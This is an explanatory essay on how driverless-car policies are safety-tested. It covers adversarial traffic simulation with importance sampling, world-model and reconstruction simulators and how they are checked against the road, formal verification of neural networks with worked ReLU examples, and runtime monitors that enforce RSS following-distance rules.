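Adaptive stress testing searches for crashes without estimating how often they happen. A learning algorithm controls the other road users, and sometimes the sensor errors, and receives a score for each run. It loses many points if there is no crash, and −log(P) points for every action with probability P, so less likely actions lose more points. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the run with the best score is the most probable sequence of events that ends in a crash. For example, a crash that requires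 one pedestrian to take a 1-in-1,000 action scores better than a crash that requires three drivers each to take a 1-in-50 action, because the three actions together have a probability of 1 in 125,000. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues applied the method to driving in *Adaptive stress testing for autonomous vehicles* (2018).

Without the penalty for unlikely actions, an adversary with enough control over traffic could make any car crash. The penalty requires a model of what people are likely to do. *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (2024) describes a related search in which a network trained to imitate human drivers scores how natural each move is.

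This gives engineers a list of plausible failures to fix, but it is less useful to a regulator because the most likely type of crash may account for only a small share of all crashes. If a policy has one way of crashing with a probability of 1 in a million and 5,000 others with a probability of 1 in 100 million each, the less likely ones together cause 98% of its crashes.

### Training the traffic to test the car

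*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) combined a learned adversary with importance sampling. In one experiment, the algorithm controlled the eight cars nearest to the test vehicle, choosing one of 33 actions for each car every tenth of a second. Hardly any of the 1.4 trillion possible combinations at each step lead to a crash. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm made no progress, because almost all of its training data came from uneventful driving.

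The researchers removed the moments when no crash was close, which eliminated 80.5% of the runs completely and 99.3% of all time steps. The algorithm then learned to cause crashes from the remaining "dense" data. In one crash, three cars boxed in the test vehicle.

To estimate a crash rate, the researchers instead scored the algorithm on the variance of the weighted estimate, so it learned when a dangerous move would make the estimate more precise. In the resulting simulator, the other cars drive normally almost all the time, but occasionally one makes a dangerous move. The computer can calculate the weight from the known probability of that move.

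The basic experiment used 400-metre runs on a two-lane highway. In ordinary traffic, the test vehicle crashed about once in 6.3 million runs. Estimating that rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence, takes 190 million runs in ordinary traffic but took an average of 91,000 in the trained traffic, or 2,100 times fewer. This reduction was smaller than the increase in crash frequency, which was about 20,000-fold, because the crashes in trained traffic had unequal weights. These weights add noise to the estimate, so the test needed about 290 crashes, compared with 30 in ordinary traffic. The reduction was 940-fold for 25-kilometre trips and about 2,400-fold at a busy roundabout in Germany.

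The highest reported speed-up, around 100,000-fold, comes from tests of a real car on two tracks. A Lincoln running Autoware, an open-source driving system, drove on the physical roads while a computer added virtual traffic around it. The estimates settled after 156 runs on a highway track and 117 on an urban one. With ordinary traffic, the same estimates would have taken 25 million and 21 million runs. These two figures must be calculated, since no track could host that many runs.

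Feng and colleagues checked their estimates against 234 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic. The trained traffic gave matching results for crash rate, crash types, impact speeds and near-misses. By "unbiased" they mean that the two kinds of simulated traffic agree on average. They modelled the ordinary traffic on recordings of real driving and assumed it represented real traffic, but the experiment did not test that assumption.

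The ordinary runs also exposed a faulty version of the sampler, which learned only from traffic it generated itself. Crashes became much more frequent during training, yet the estimated crash rate was too low. The researchers noticed because they already knew the correct rate from the ordinary runs. Someone testing a system that crashes far less often might not be able to do enough ordinary runs to make that comparison.

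The Michigan group has since turned the method into a test that an outside body could run. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to the latest version of Autoware in a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's urban test track. Autoware crashed about once every 332 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. It also stopped unexpectedly in certain roundabouts, a fault that wasn't in any catalogue, and its developers corrected this after the researchers reported it.

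This result is weak evidence about commercial robotaxis, since Autoware is mainly a research platform. But it shows that outsiders can estimate a crash rate without examining the software's internals. They were able to run Autoware in their own simulator because anyone can download it. For a commercial system, a regulator would need the developer to supply either a version that runs in the regulator's simulator or a car to drive on a track among virtual traffic.

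The choice of human crash rate would also need more care for a system safer than Autoware. Liu and colleagues use 3.0 crashes per million miles, from Michigan records, while the 2023 paper uses about 1.9, for the whole United States. Autoware fails against either figure, but a system with 2.4 crashes per million miles would pass against the Michigan rate and fail against the national one.

*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors for Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) lists other current ways to provoke rare events: adjusting a scenario's parameters until it becomes dangerous, steering a learned traffic model towards crashes, and having a large language model write the colliding paths directly. All of these can find faults, but to estimate a rate, the tester also needs each event's probability on the road and in the simulator, and a language model that writes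 a plausible crash doesn't provide either one.

### What the policy sees

A traffic simulator can represent cars as moving boxes, but an end-to-end policy needs camera images. The cheapest source is log replay, in which engineers feed the policy recorded images and examine what it would have done. The recording doesn't change when the policy brakes, so engineers also call this open-loop testing. Guan and colleagues warn that a close match between the policy's path and the recorded one is limited evidence of safe driving.

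In closed-loop simulation, the policy's actions change its next observations, but other road users may still follow their recorded paths. If the policy brakes earlier than the recorded car did, a van behind may hit it because the van cannot respond. A reactive simulator gives the van a model driver, whose behaviour affects the estimated crash rate.

Neural reconstruction produces the images by fitting a three-dimensional model to a recorded drive and rendering it from new positions. The images are realistic near the recorded path. Farther away, they may contain blur, missing surfaces or floating fragments, because the cameras never captured what the policy should see from there.

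A generative world model is a network that has learned from many recordings to produce new video in response to the policy's actions. NVIDIA trained one such model, OmniDreams, on about 21,500 hours of driving from 15 countries. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) explains how it works with a separate simulator that tracks the position of the road and of every vehicle:

1. The policy chooses a path.
2. The simulator moves the car and the other road users.
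3. OmniDreams receives the new positions as lines and boxes, along with its recent frames and a text description of conditions such as snow.
4. It generates the next frames, and the policy uses them to choose again.

The same paper describes Waymo's World Model, which generates both camera and lidar data from driving inputs, scene layouts and written prompts.

World models can simulate situations that few cars have recorded, such as a storm or a mattress on a car roof. They don't establish how often these situations occur, so a tester still needs another source for P(x) to estimate a crash rate. World models also need much more computing than reconstruction, which makes ordinary Monte Carlo estimation even less practical.

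Errors can also accumulate in generated video. NVIDIA used a standard score to measure how much OmniDreams' output differed from real video, with lower scores being better. With its best training method, the score rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds of a 20-second drive to 268.4 in the last five. OmniDreams also generates frames in batches, so in one comparison the policies could choose a new path only every 0.53 seconds. UN Regulation 157 allows an ADS 0.35 seconds to react to a cut-in. At 30 m/s, a car travels 16 metres between decisions, so the simulator's delay, rather than the policy, could cause some simulated crashes.

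### Checking the simulator against the road

NVIDIA compared OmniDreams with NuRec, its reconstruction simulator, on 501 recorded scenes. The ranking of four policies by collisions and departures from the road was the same in both simulators. The paper overstates this result when it calls it direct evidence that OmniDreams is "a faithful proxy of the real world". NuRec is itself a simulator, and three of the four policies were the same model with four, two or one cameras, so their order was easy to predict. The comparison also counted only incidents within 4 metres of the recorded path. NuRec is no longer a reliable reference further away, where OmniDreams should have its greatest advantage.

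A correct ranking can help a developer choose between two policies, but it isn't enough for a safety standard. If a simulator underestimated every policy's crash rate by half, the ranking would still be correct, but an ADS with nearly twice the permitted rate would pass.

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared simulation with real driving. The researchers, most of them at NVIDIA, took 138 real drives through intersections and reconstructed each one in simulation with the same policy. They measured the shortest distance to another vehicle in each real drive and in its simulated version. The real and simulated distances had a correlation of 0.995, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

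They used this relationship to get more information from the real drives, with the help of 781 additional simulated ones. If F is the real measurement and G the simulated one, the estimate is

average F − β × (average G on the paired drives − average G on the additional drives)

where β depends on how closely F and G move together. If the paired drives happened to be easier than usual, the simulations reveal this and the formula corrects for it. A constant error in the simulator cancels out because it appears in both averages of G. By the researchers' calculation, real driving alone would have needed 807 drives to give an equally precise answer. When they tried the method on a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07 and the simulations saved almost nothing.

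This is good evidence that the simulator reproduced ordinary distances between cars, but not that it reproduced crashes. If none of the 138 real drives ends in a crash, F is zero for all of them, so it can't be correlated with the simulated crashes. Luo and colleagues say their method estimates averages and may not capture rare, severe outcomes.

Liu and colleagues compared their simulator with crash records. Their simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan between 2016 and 2021, and the mix of crash types and locations was close to that in Ann Arbor. They had no road data to check the simulated traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights.

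A simulator that matches human crash rates may still give the wrong rate for an ADS, because an ADS may cause different conflicts. For example, how often Autoware's unexplained stops lead to a crash depends on how quickly the driver behind responds, and such stops contribute little to human crash totals. In a separate test of 574 scenes in NVIDIA's simulator, the company's Alpamayo 1.5 driving policy had a collision in 6.9% of scenes, and most were rear collisions. If the simulated drivers behind it are less alert than real ones, the estimate includes crashes that would not happen on the road, and if they are more alert, it misses some that would happen.

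Pedestrians can bias the result just as much. Michigan's scenario tests ended in a collision 79% of the time when a pedestrian crossed Autoware's path away from a crosswalk, but never when the pedestrian used one. Autoware's estimated rate of pedestrian crashes therefore depends heavily on how often simulated pedestrians cross away from crosswalks. Smaller errors also multiply. If a simulator underestimates each of three rates by 20% (how often people step into the road, how often the policy fails to stop, and how often the person fails to jump clear), its estimated crash rate is only 0.8³, or 51%, of the true rate.

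Appearance matters too, because a learned policy may respond to details that a human tester would ignore. NVIDIA says that reconstruction handles the movement of arms and legs poorly and that OmniDreams produces more natural pedestrians. But NVIDIA's comparison is of the images and doesn't measure how much the difference changes a pedestrian crash rate.

### A developer's own account

*NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, by Topan, Anand and colleagues, describes how NVIDIA thinks developers should build and check this kind of evidence. NVIDIA is describing its own method, and it sells some of the tools. The brief gives the usual safety target as no more than one fatality per 10 million to 100 million hours, about ten times better than human drivers.

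The brief's more modest worked example requires a driver-assistance system to have no more than one serious conflict per 20,000 hours. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 60,000 hours without a failure. Since the requirement concerns turns at intersections, engineers can simulate just those parts of the recordings. The brief recommends closed-loop simulation for these turns because other drivers respond to the turning car. It considers log replay sufficient for false emergency braking, since any unwarranted braking command already counts as a failure.

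To test rarer dangers, engineers edit recorded drives, for example by changing the timing of a crossing car or adding a van that blocks the view. The unedited recordings are supposed to keep the statistics close to customers' real driving. However, the brief doesn't explain how to estimate how often an edited event would happen, and without that estimate, crashes in edited drives can't be counted toward a crash rate.

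To check a simulator, Topan and colleagues recommend repeating a real drive in simulation with the same vehicle and software and recording any difference. This is a sensible test with limited statistical power. If 1,000 ordinary drives show no important difference, the tester can be 95% confident that such differences occur in fewer than 0.3% of drives. But if one drive in 100,000 ends in a crash, 0.3% is 300 times the crash rate, so the simulator could still be wrong about every crash.

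The brief organises the evidence for a simulator's credibility into five areas:

- its intended use and limits;
- control of the data, staff and software versions;
- checks that the code works correctly;
- comparison with real measurements, including the uncertainty;
- a final judgement on whether the simulator is suitable for the particular claim.

This follows the structure in the UN rules, which require manufacturers to show that their simulations are credible. It gives an auditor a good list of documents to request, but the brief contains no measurements of how NVIDIA's simulators differ from the road. The inspection company TÜV Rheinland has assessed NVIDIA's safety planning and testing strategy for its driverless system, but that assessment did not check a simulated crash rate.

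### When policy and simulator learn from the same recordings

NVIDIA also turned OmniDreams into a driving policy by training it further to predict a path. In the test of 574 scenes, the policy had collisions in 4.2%, against 6.9% for Alpamayo 1.5, although it has about a fifth as many weights. In the comparison of simulators, it ranked first of the four policies in both NuRec and OmniDreams, so its lead cannot be due only to being tested in the model it was built from.

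Building the policy and the simulator from the same recordings can also give them the same gaps, which are harder to notice. If the recordings contain few wheelchair users, the policy may not learn how to drive around them, and the simulator may rarely generate them or may make them move unrealistically. Suppose the policy mishandles 10% of the kinds of hazard on the road and the simulator omits 10%. The test misses about a tenth of the policy's faults if the gaps are independent, but it could miss all of them if both gaps come from the same missing recordings. NVIDIA excluded the scenes it had used to train the new policy, so the policy could not succeed by memory, but scenes held back from the same collection probably lack the same hazards.

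A regulator could reduce this risk by having someone other than the developer collect recordings and build the simulated traffic, including cases from crash reports and hospital records that the developer has never used. It could also require the developer to publish, before release, predictions for events common enough to check. Suppose the simulator predicts two police-reported crashes per million miles, and the fleet drives 4 million miles in its first week. If the predicted rate is right, the fleet should have about eight crashes that week, with less than a 1% chance of sixteen or more. This check would expose a wrong prediction quickly, but passing it would support the simulator's estimates only for common crashes, not for deaths.

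## Proving properties of the network itself

A simulator runs the policy on one sequence of images at a time, so any estimate from simulation is based on a sample. Formal verification can use the network's weights to prove that the output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated set, even an infinite one. Passing 299 random tests shows, with 95% confidence, that a policy fails in less than 1% of the tested range. A proof over the same range would rule out failure anywhere in it, without needing a confidence level.

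A proof of this kind shows that a ≤ f(x) ≤ b for every input x in a set X, where f is the network and a and b are the limits on its output. Finding the exact smallest and largest outputs is slow, so most tools calculate a lower bound L and an upper bound U that are certain to enclose them. If L and U lie within the limits, so does every output. If they don't, either the network breaks a limit for some input or the bounds are too wide, and the calculation alone doesn't show which.

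### Following an interval through two neurons

Most of these methods were first developed for networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise outputs zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Take a network with two of them. Its input s is the strength of fog, from 0 (clear) to 1 (full), and its output y is the change in steering, in degrees, that the fog causes:

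- h₁ = max(0, s)
- h₂ = max(0, 2s − 1)
- y = h₁ − h₂

Suppose a change of up to 0.6 degrees either way is safe. A tester who tries clear air and full fog finds y = 0 both times.

The simplest way to bound y for all strengths is to carry an interval through the network:

1. Since s lies between 0 and 1, so does h₁.
2. 2s − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1.
3. The smallest possible y is 0 − 1 = −1, and the largest is 1 − 0 = 1.

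This range is too wide to prove the limit of 0.6. The true range is much narrower, from 0 to 0.5, with y reaching its maximum at s = 0.5. The calculated range is wider because it treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, although both depend on s. For y to equal 1, h₁ would have to be 1, which requires full fog, and h₂ would have to be 0, which requires fog of half strength or less. In a network with many layers, this excess usually builds up from one layer to the next.

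### Lines in place of intervals

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, a method that reduces the excess by bounding each neuron's output between two straight lines. If a ReLU's input z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, its output lies below the line u(z − l)/(u − l) and above the line αz, for any slope α from 0 to 1.

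For h₂, l is −1 and u is 1, so the upper line is (z + 1)/2. Since z = 2s − 1, this is just s. Take the flat line 0 (α = 0) as the lower one. The other neuron needs no lines, because its input is never negative and h₁ equals s exactly. As y contains −h₂, the upper line for h₂ gives the lower bound on y, and the lower line gives the upper bound:

- y ≥ s − s = 0
- y ≤ s − 0 ≤ 1

The lower bound is now exact, but the upper bound is still twice the true maximum. In a deeper network, CROWN makes these substitutions one layer at a time from the output back to the input, choosing the upper or lower line for each neuron by the sign of the weight that multiplies it. This produces a linear function of the input, and a computer can find its largest and smallest values directly. Zhang and colleagues could bound a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

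Splitting the input set at s = 0.5 closes the remaining gap. For s from 0 to 0.5, 2s − 1 is never positive, so h₂ is 0 and y = s. For s from 0.5 to 1, h₂ is exactly 2s − 1 and y = 1 − s. In both halves y lies between 0 and 0.5, which proves that it stays within the limit of 0.6 for every strength of fog. If the limit were 0.4, the same calculation would show that the worst case is half-strength fog. Running the network once at s = 0.5 would confirm the failure, which a tester who tried only s = 0 and s = 1 would have missed.

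### Exact solvers and the limit on size

Exact solvers rely on the fact that a ReLU network is a linear function once each ReLU is fixed as on or off. With n undecided neurons there are 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Reluplex, published in 2017, and its successor Marabou avoid trying them all. They encode the network and the negation of the desired property as constraints, then search for an input that satisfies all of them. They fix a neuron as on or off only when necessary, and rule out every combination that contains a contradiction already found. If no input satisfies the constraints, the property holds.

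An exact solver always reaches an answer given enough time. But the problem is NP-complete, and the running time of every known method grows exponentially in the worst case. Zhang and colleagues report that Reluplex could take several hours to find the smallest harmful change to a single input of a network with 300 neurons.

Those 300-neuron networks come from ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on turns to avoid collisions, and they are still a standard test. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that the original proofs took between seconds and days, and that some never finished. In the 2025 competition, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds each. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, runs on graphics processors. It combines CROWN's lines with splitting and searches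 for good slopes for the lines. In the fog example, a lower line with slope ½ gives y ≤ s − (2s − 1)/2 = 0.5 without any split.

The table gives the winner's results on some of the other problems. A problem counts as solved if the tool proved the property or found an input that breaks it.

| Network | Number of weights | Inputs that can vary | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 100% |
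| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 62.5% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 64.5% |
| Image generators joined to distance estimators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 100% |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 100% |

Network size alone doesn't determine the result, since the tool did worst on some of the smallest networks. The result also depends on how many inputs can vary and by how much. The strong result on VGG16 comes from only 18 problems, some of which let only one pixel change. The transformer and CIFAR-100 problems are harder than average because their proposers had removed those that plain CROWN could solve. Even so, the transformer problems let each pixel change by only 1/255 of the brightness range, and the tool had 100 seconds for each problem.

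α,β-CROWN solved 43 of 45 problems on a set of traffic-sign classifiers, all 43 by finding altered pixels that made the network misread the sign. This result is useful to a safety assessor, but a manufacturer would hope for proof that such changes can't cause a misreading.

A proof also depends on the software that produces it. One test in the competition contained 50 deliberately false properties with counterexamples that are hard to find. The tool NeuralSAT reported 12 of them as true, and CORA reported 18. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but its own team had written the test. Kaulen and colleagues also found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another, because the computers rounded numbers differently. One of their long-term aims is to require tools to output a proof that a separate program can check. An outsider would then not have to trust the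 tool that the manufacturer used. VNN-COMP scheduled its next round for July 2026, so current tools may do better than these figures.

### A steering network on two simulated roads

To prove something about driving, researchers have to express a road condition as a set of network inputs. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) does this for small end-to-end steering networks in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The simulated car, a Tesla Model 3 with one camera, drove at a constant 20 miles per hour on a highway loop and on an urban arterial road with tighter bends. The network controlled only the steering.

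For each road, they trained one network on clear weather alone and another on clear weather, fog, night and low sun. Bound propagation takes longer on larger networks, so they first trained a large network and then trained small ones to imitate it. The small highway networks had 5,152 and 15,456 ReLUs, and the small arterial networks had 50,944 and 101,888.

Ghalan and colleagues recorded pairs of images from identical camera positions, one in clear weather and one in a degraded condition, and blended them:

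x(s) = x_clear + s × (x_condition − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1

Thousands of pixels depend on the single number s, so the verifier only has to handle one unknown. The researchers cut its range into 16 pieces and applied CROWN to each, much as in the two-neuron example. With only four pieces, one bound was 7% above the limit.

The limit itself came from the width of the lane. A lane of 3.5 metres and a car of 2.164 metres leave 0.668 metres, or 2.19 feet, on either side. If a constant steering error Δδ lasts for T seconds at speed v, a car with wheelbase L drifts sideways by about

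v² × T² × Δδ / (2L)

With T = 1.85 seconds, setting this equal to 0.668 metres gives a permitted error of 0.84 degrees. Ghalan and colleagues chose this T based on the steering errors at which cars began to leave the lane on the highway, and used the same value on the arterial.

They compared this limit with the average steering error along the route, measuring error as the difference from the same network's steering in clear weather. They used the average because a brief error in one direction followed by one in the other hardly moves the car. When they tried using the single worst image, the test rejected networks that drove without trouble. The fog could have a different strength at every position, and a network earned a certificate for a condition if no choice of strengths could push the average past 0.84 degrees.

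They also drove three laps in each condition. The distances below are the furthest that the car strayed from the centre of its lane.

| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear weather only | 1.32 ft, certified | left the lane, not certified | left the lane, not certified |
| Highway, all four conditions | 0.37 ft, certified | 0.85 ft, certified | 0.54 ft, certified |
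| Arterial, clear weather only | left the lane, not certified | left the lane, not certified | left the lane, not certified |
| Arterial, all four conditions | 1.95 ft, not certified | 1.00 ft, not certified | 2.19 ft, certified |

All four networks also held their lanes in clear weather, where the certificate is automatic because the difference from clear-weather steering is zero.

The certificate matched the drive in ten of the twelve cases, and no certified network left its lane. All six highway cases matched, but they are weaker evidence because T came from that road. The arterial was the real test of the method, and four of its six cases matched.

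### Failures between the tests

The arterial network trained only on clear weather exceeded the steering error limit at intermediate strengths of fog and low sun, but not at full strength. In fog, its average error peaked at 1.01 times the limit at s = 0.41 and fell to 0.69 times the limit at full strength. In low sun, it peaked at 1.87 times the limit at s = 0.60 and fell to 0.37 times the limit at full strength. A calculation at full strength alone would have missed both failures. This network has 50,944 neurons, but its error follows the same pattern as in the two-neuron example.

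Ghalan and colleagues use these intermediate strengths to explain why the car left its lane on every lap. But the laps took place at full strength, where the calculated error was within the limit. Something that the average misses, such as a large error in one bend, must have sent the car out of its lane. The car did fail, as the withheld certificates implied, but possibly for a different reason. Nobody drove the car at 0.41 or 0.60, and the paper leaves those drives to future work.

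The certificate and the drive disagreed in two cases, fog and night, both with the arterial network trained on all four conditions. The network drove cleanly, and no single strength of fog or darkness pushed its error past the limit. But the strength could also vary along the road, and the researchers found patterns that raised the error to 1.18 times the limit in fog and 1.21 times at night. These patterns violated the stated property, so a tighter bound would not have helped.

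A regulator should care about such patterns only if they occur. The positions were about 14 metres apart. Fog rarely thickens and clears over that distance, but light from street lamps or shade from trees can vary. CARLA applies a condition evenly to the whole road, so a simulated drive could not have produced these patterns.

The paper overstates the proof's advantage over testing by contrasting the certificate with 10¹³³ combinations, for ten strengths at each of 133 positions on the arterial. Because the strengths are independent and the test uses their average, a tester can find the worst strength at each position separately and then average the results. Ten strengths at 133 positions need only 1,330 runs of the network on single images, and a thousand strengths need 133,000, which still takes little compute. With one unknown per image, dense sampling would probably find nearly everything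 that the proof finds. A proof has a much greater advantage when many things vary at once, although its bounds are also loosest then.

### What the certificate leaves out

The arterial network trained on all four conditions received its only certificate in low sun, where the car strayed the full 2.19 feet. At night it strayed only 1.00 foot, less than in clear weather, but received no certificate. The certificate bounds how much a condition changes the steering on average. It doesn't describe the car's path or account for faults the network already has in clear weather. It also covers only views from the recorded positions, so it doesn't cover what a car sees after drifting half a metre to the left.

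The arterial results also depend heavily on T. The permitted error is proportional to 1/T², so setting T to 1.5 seconds, roughly how long people take to react to a surprise, would raise it by half. The error at 41% fog would then fall to 0.66 of the limit, and the errors on the two patterns that made the other network lose its certificates would fall to 0.78 and 0.80. The highway verdicts are less sensitive to T and stay the same across a range whose largest value is 1.7 times its smallest. The permitted error depends just as much on speed. At 60 miles per hour with the same T, it would be a ninth as large, or about 0.09 degrees.

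A blended image may not resemble any real road scene. In the standard formula for fog, contrast falls exponentially with distance. If full fog leaves a distant sign with 10% of its contrast, fog of half the density would leave √0.1, or 32%, but an equal blend of the clear and foggy images would leave 55%. An equal blend of day and night images contains faint sunlight and half-strength headlights, unlike a real image taken at dusk. The verified set therefore includes images that no camera would record and omits some real ones.

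Ghalan and colleagues had tried the fog formula first. It reproduced the simulator's images fairly well, but the network reacted to it far more strongly than to the simulator's own fog. Photographs of real roads didn't work because the clear and foggy pictures came from separate drives, so the car's position and the surroundings had changed too. The team left out rain because CARLA renders it partly at random, and two fixed images cannot represent that randomness.

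All of this evidence comes from a simulator and covers only low-speed steering, with no decisions to brake or give way. But anyone can repeat the calculation, as a verifiable standard requires, because Ghalan and colleagues published the networks, images and code. A commercial developer would have to give an assessor the same access to its weights.

### Size, or a description of the inputs

NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion weights, about 250 times as many as VGG16, the largest network in the competition table. The language models inside vision-language-action policies are also transformers, which are hard to verify. The small vision transformers in the table had at most 76,000 weights, yet the winning tool solved only 62.5% of the problems about them. Driving models can also have much larger inputs. A highway network in the steering study took one image of 84 by 28 pixels, or 7,056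 numbers, while Wayve's early model took tens of millions of numbers ten times a second.

Published research on end-to-end driving relies on evidence other than formal proofs. Guan and colleagues' survey lists the evidence for 20 representative methods and benchmarks, mainly simulated routes and comparisons with recorded driving, along with one demonstration on real roads. None of the entries is a formal certificate. The survey's categories of evaluation don't include proofs, which suggests that researchers in this field rarely attempt them. The survey also lists safety assurance during driving as an open problem.

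The main obstacle is specifying the inputs that a proof must cover, rather than the size of the network, which better tools and faster computers might eventually overcome. Even with a verifier that could handle any network instantly, a regulator who wanted proof that the car brakes for every pedestrian in its path would have to supply the set of inputs, and that requires the missing definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

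The usual substitute is the set of images made by changing each pixel of a photograph by a small amount. If each pixel can change by up to 1/255 of the brightness range, the set includes the same scene with slight noise, but not the same person one step further left. Where the edge of a dark coat moves across a pale wall, some pixels change by more than half the brightness range. A set that allows changes that large at every pixel also includes an image of the wall without the person, for which braking could be wrong.

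Physical descriptions are better but so far very narrow. For example, one set of problems in the 2025 competition covers images from a moving camera in an indoor scene, but the camera may move only about 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees.

Another approach connects an image-generating network to the network under test. In one such benchmark, five numbers (the distance to a vehicle ahead and four that control the surroundings) determine each image, and the verifier checks whether the second network estimates the distance correctly. Three tools settled all 21 of these problems, proving nine properties and finding counterexamples to the other twelve, even though the joined networks had up to 68 million weights. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and checking the generator against real roads requires sampling, as it does for a simulator.

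There are good reasons to think size is the deeper obstacle. No tool today can verify a policy as large as Alpamayo, even for a set of inputs that is easy to describe, such as blends of two images. Shrinking the network makes it drive worse. Ghalan and colleagues trained sixteen more small networks for the arterial, and none met a stricter driving standard. The two obstacles also make each other worse, because a more realistic image generator is another large network that the verifier has to include, and a wider set of inputs loosens the bounds.

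The lack of a description is still a deeper obstacle than size. Researchers have partly addressed size with tools and methods such as graphics processors, training that makes networks easier to verify, and input sets with few unknowns. These have cut the time needed to solve the ACAS Xu problems from days to under two minutes, but none of them defines a pedestrian. Ghalan and colleagues similarly believe, from their own experience, that describing the disturbance is a greater obstacle for formal methods than solving the mathematics. A proof over a narrow set of inputs can still find faults that tests at a few fixed disturbance strengths would miss, even if the set leaves out some inputs that matter.

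The input set is easiest to describe when the network receives measurements instead of images. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a car-following problem in which a controller with five layers of 20 neurons receives speeds and the distance to the car ahead. The input set is a few ranges of numbers, and the tools try to prove that the following car keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead starts to slow down. Such a proof assumes that the measured distance is correct. In a real car, that distance comes from the sensors and usually from another trained network, whose errors the proof doesn't cover.

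## Checking the learned policy with provable rules while it drives

Researchers can prove properties of a small controller that receives a few measurements, but not yet of a commercial end-to-end policy. Engineers can instead check the policy's actions with a runtime monitor, a separate component that compares each proposed action with written rules and replaces any action that would break them. Even if the policy has billions of weights, the monitor can be short enough for a person to read and a theorem prover to verify.

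The idea is older than learned driving. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces it to the Simplex architecture, which engineers first used to try out complex new controllers on safety-critical machines. Simplex combines an untrusted high-performance controller with a safe controller that performs less well, and a monitor switches between them. In a car, the monitor has to intervene early, because braking can't prevent a crash that is a fraction of a second away. The switching rule must therefore define exactly which situations still allow the safe controller to avoid a crash.

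Such a monitor does not change when the policy is updated, so a proof about it remains valid, whereas mileage from older releases loses much of its value as evidence. Waymo's onboard path-checking layer occupies the same place in the system, but the company describes it as AI-based, so a proof of this kind may not be possible for it.

### Deriving a safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules that such a monitor can enforce. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed it at Mobileye as a mathematical version of the legal duty to take reasonable care. They do not promise that a car will never be in a crash, because a car with others on all sides can't stop them from hitting it. RSS aims for a car that never causes one. It has five rules:

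1. Don't hit the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on right of way.
4. Take care where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid any crash that you can avoid without causing another.

The first rule requires a gap that is long enough in the worst case. Let the rear car travel at v_r and the front car at v_f. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as RSS assumes it can, at B, and travels another v_f²/(2B) before it stops. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond and, at worst, accelerates at a during that time. It covers v_r × ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ. It then brakes at b or harder, which takes at most (v_r + aρ)²/(2b). The safe gap is the difference between the two cars' stopping distances:

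d = v_r × ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

or zero if this is negative. RSS assumes that b is smaller than B, so the gap is at its smallest either at the start or once both cars have stopped. There is no need to check the moments in between.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 3 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The table gives the safe gap for two values of b.

| | Own braking of 4 m/s² | Own braking of 6 m/s² |
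|---|---|---|
| Distance during the response | 10.4 m | 10.4 m |
| Distance while braking | 57.8 m | 38.5 m |
| Front car's stopping distance | 25.0 m | 25.0 m |
| Safe gap | 43.2 m | 23.9 m |

When the gap becomes too short, RSS also requires the rear car to respond. The rear car may accelerate at no more than a for up to ρ seconds, and then it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that follows this rule never hits the one in front. The car starts with a safe gap. If the gap becomes unsafe, the definition of d guarantees that the car's response will either restore a safe gap or stop the car without a collision. The same argument then applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe, and so on for the whole journey.

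The monitor can apply the rules to each nearby car separately and then use the strictest resulting limit on acceleration. Ten cars require ten short calculations, and the monitor doesn't need to consider combinations of their movements. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a computer-checked proof of the car-following rule in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, and a translation of the model into Python that preserves the proof. An outsider with the proof files could rerun such a check without trusting the developer.

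### The dispute moves to the parameters

Both safe gaps in the table follow from the same valid proof. They differ by 19 metres because they assume different values for the braking that the ADS can rely on. If cars are 4.5 metres long, a lane carries about 1,500 vehicles an hour at the longer gap and 2,500 at the shorter one. But suppose the monitor assumes braking of 6 m/s² and the ADS's worn brakes can manage only 4 m/s². If the car in front then brakes at 8 m/s², the ADS can hit it at 12.4 m/s (45 km/h), even though the monitor followed its rule exactly.

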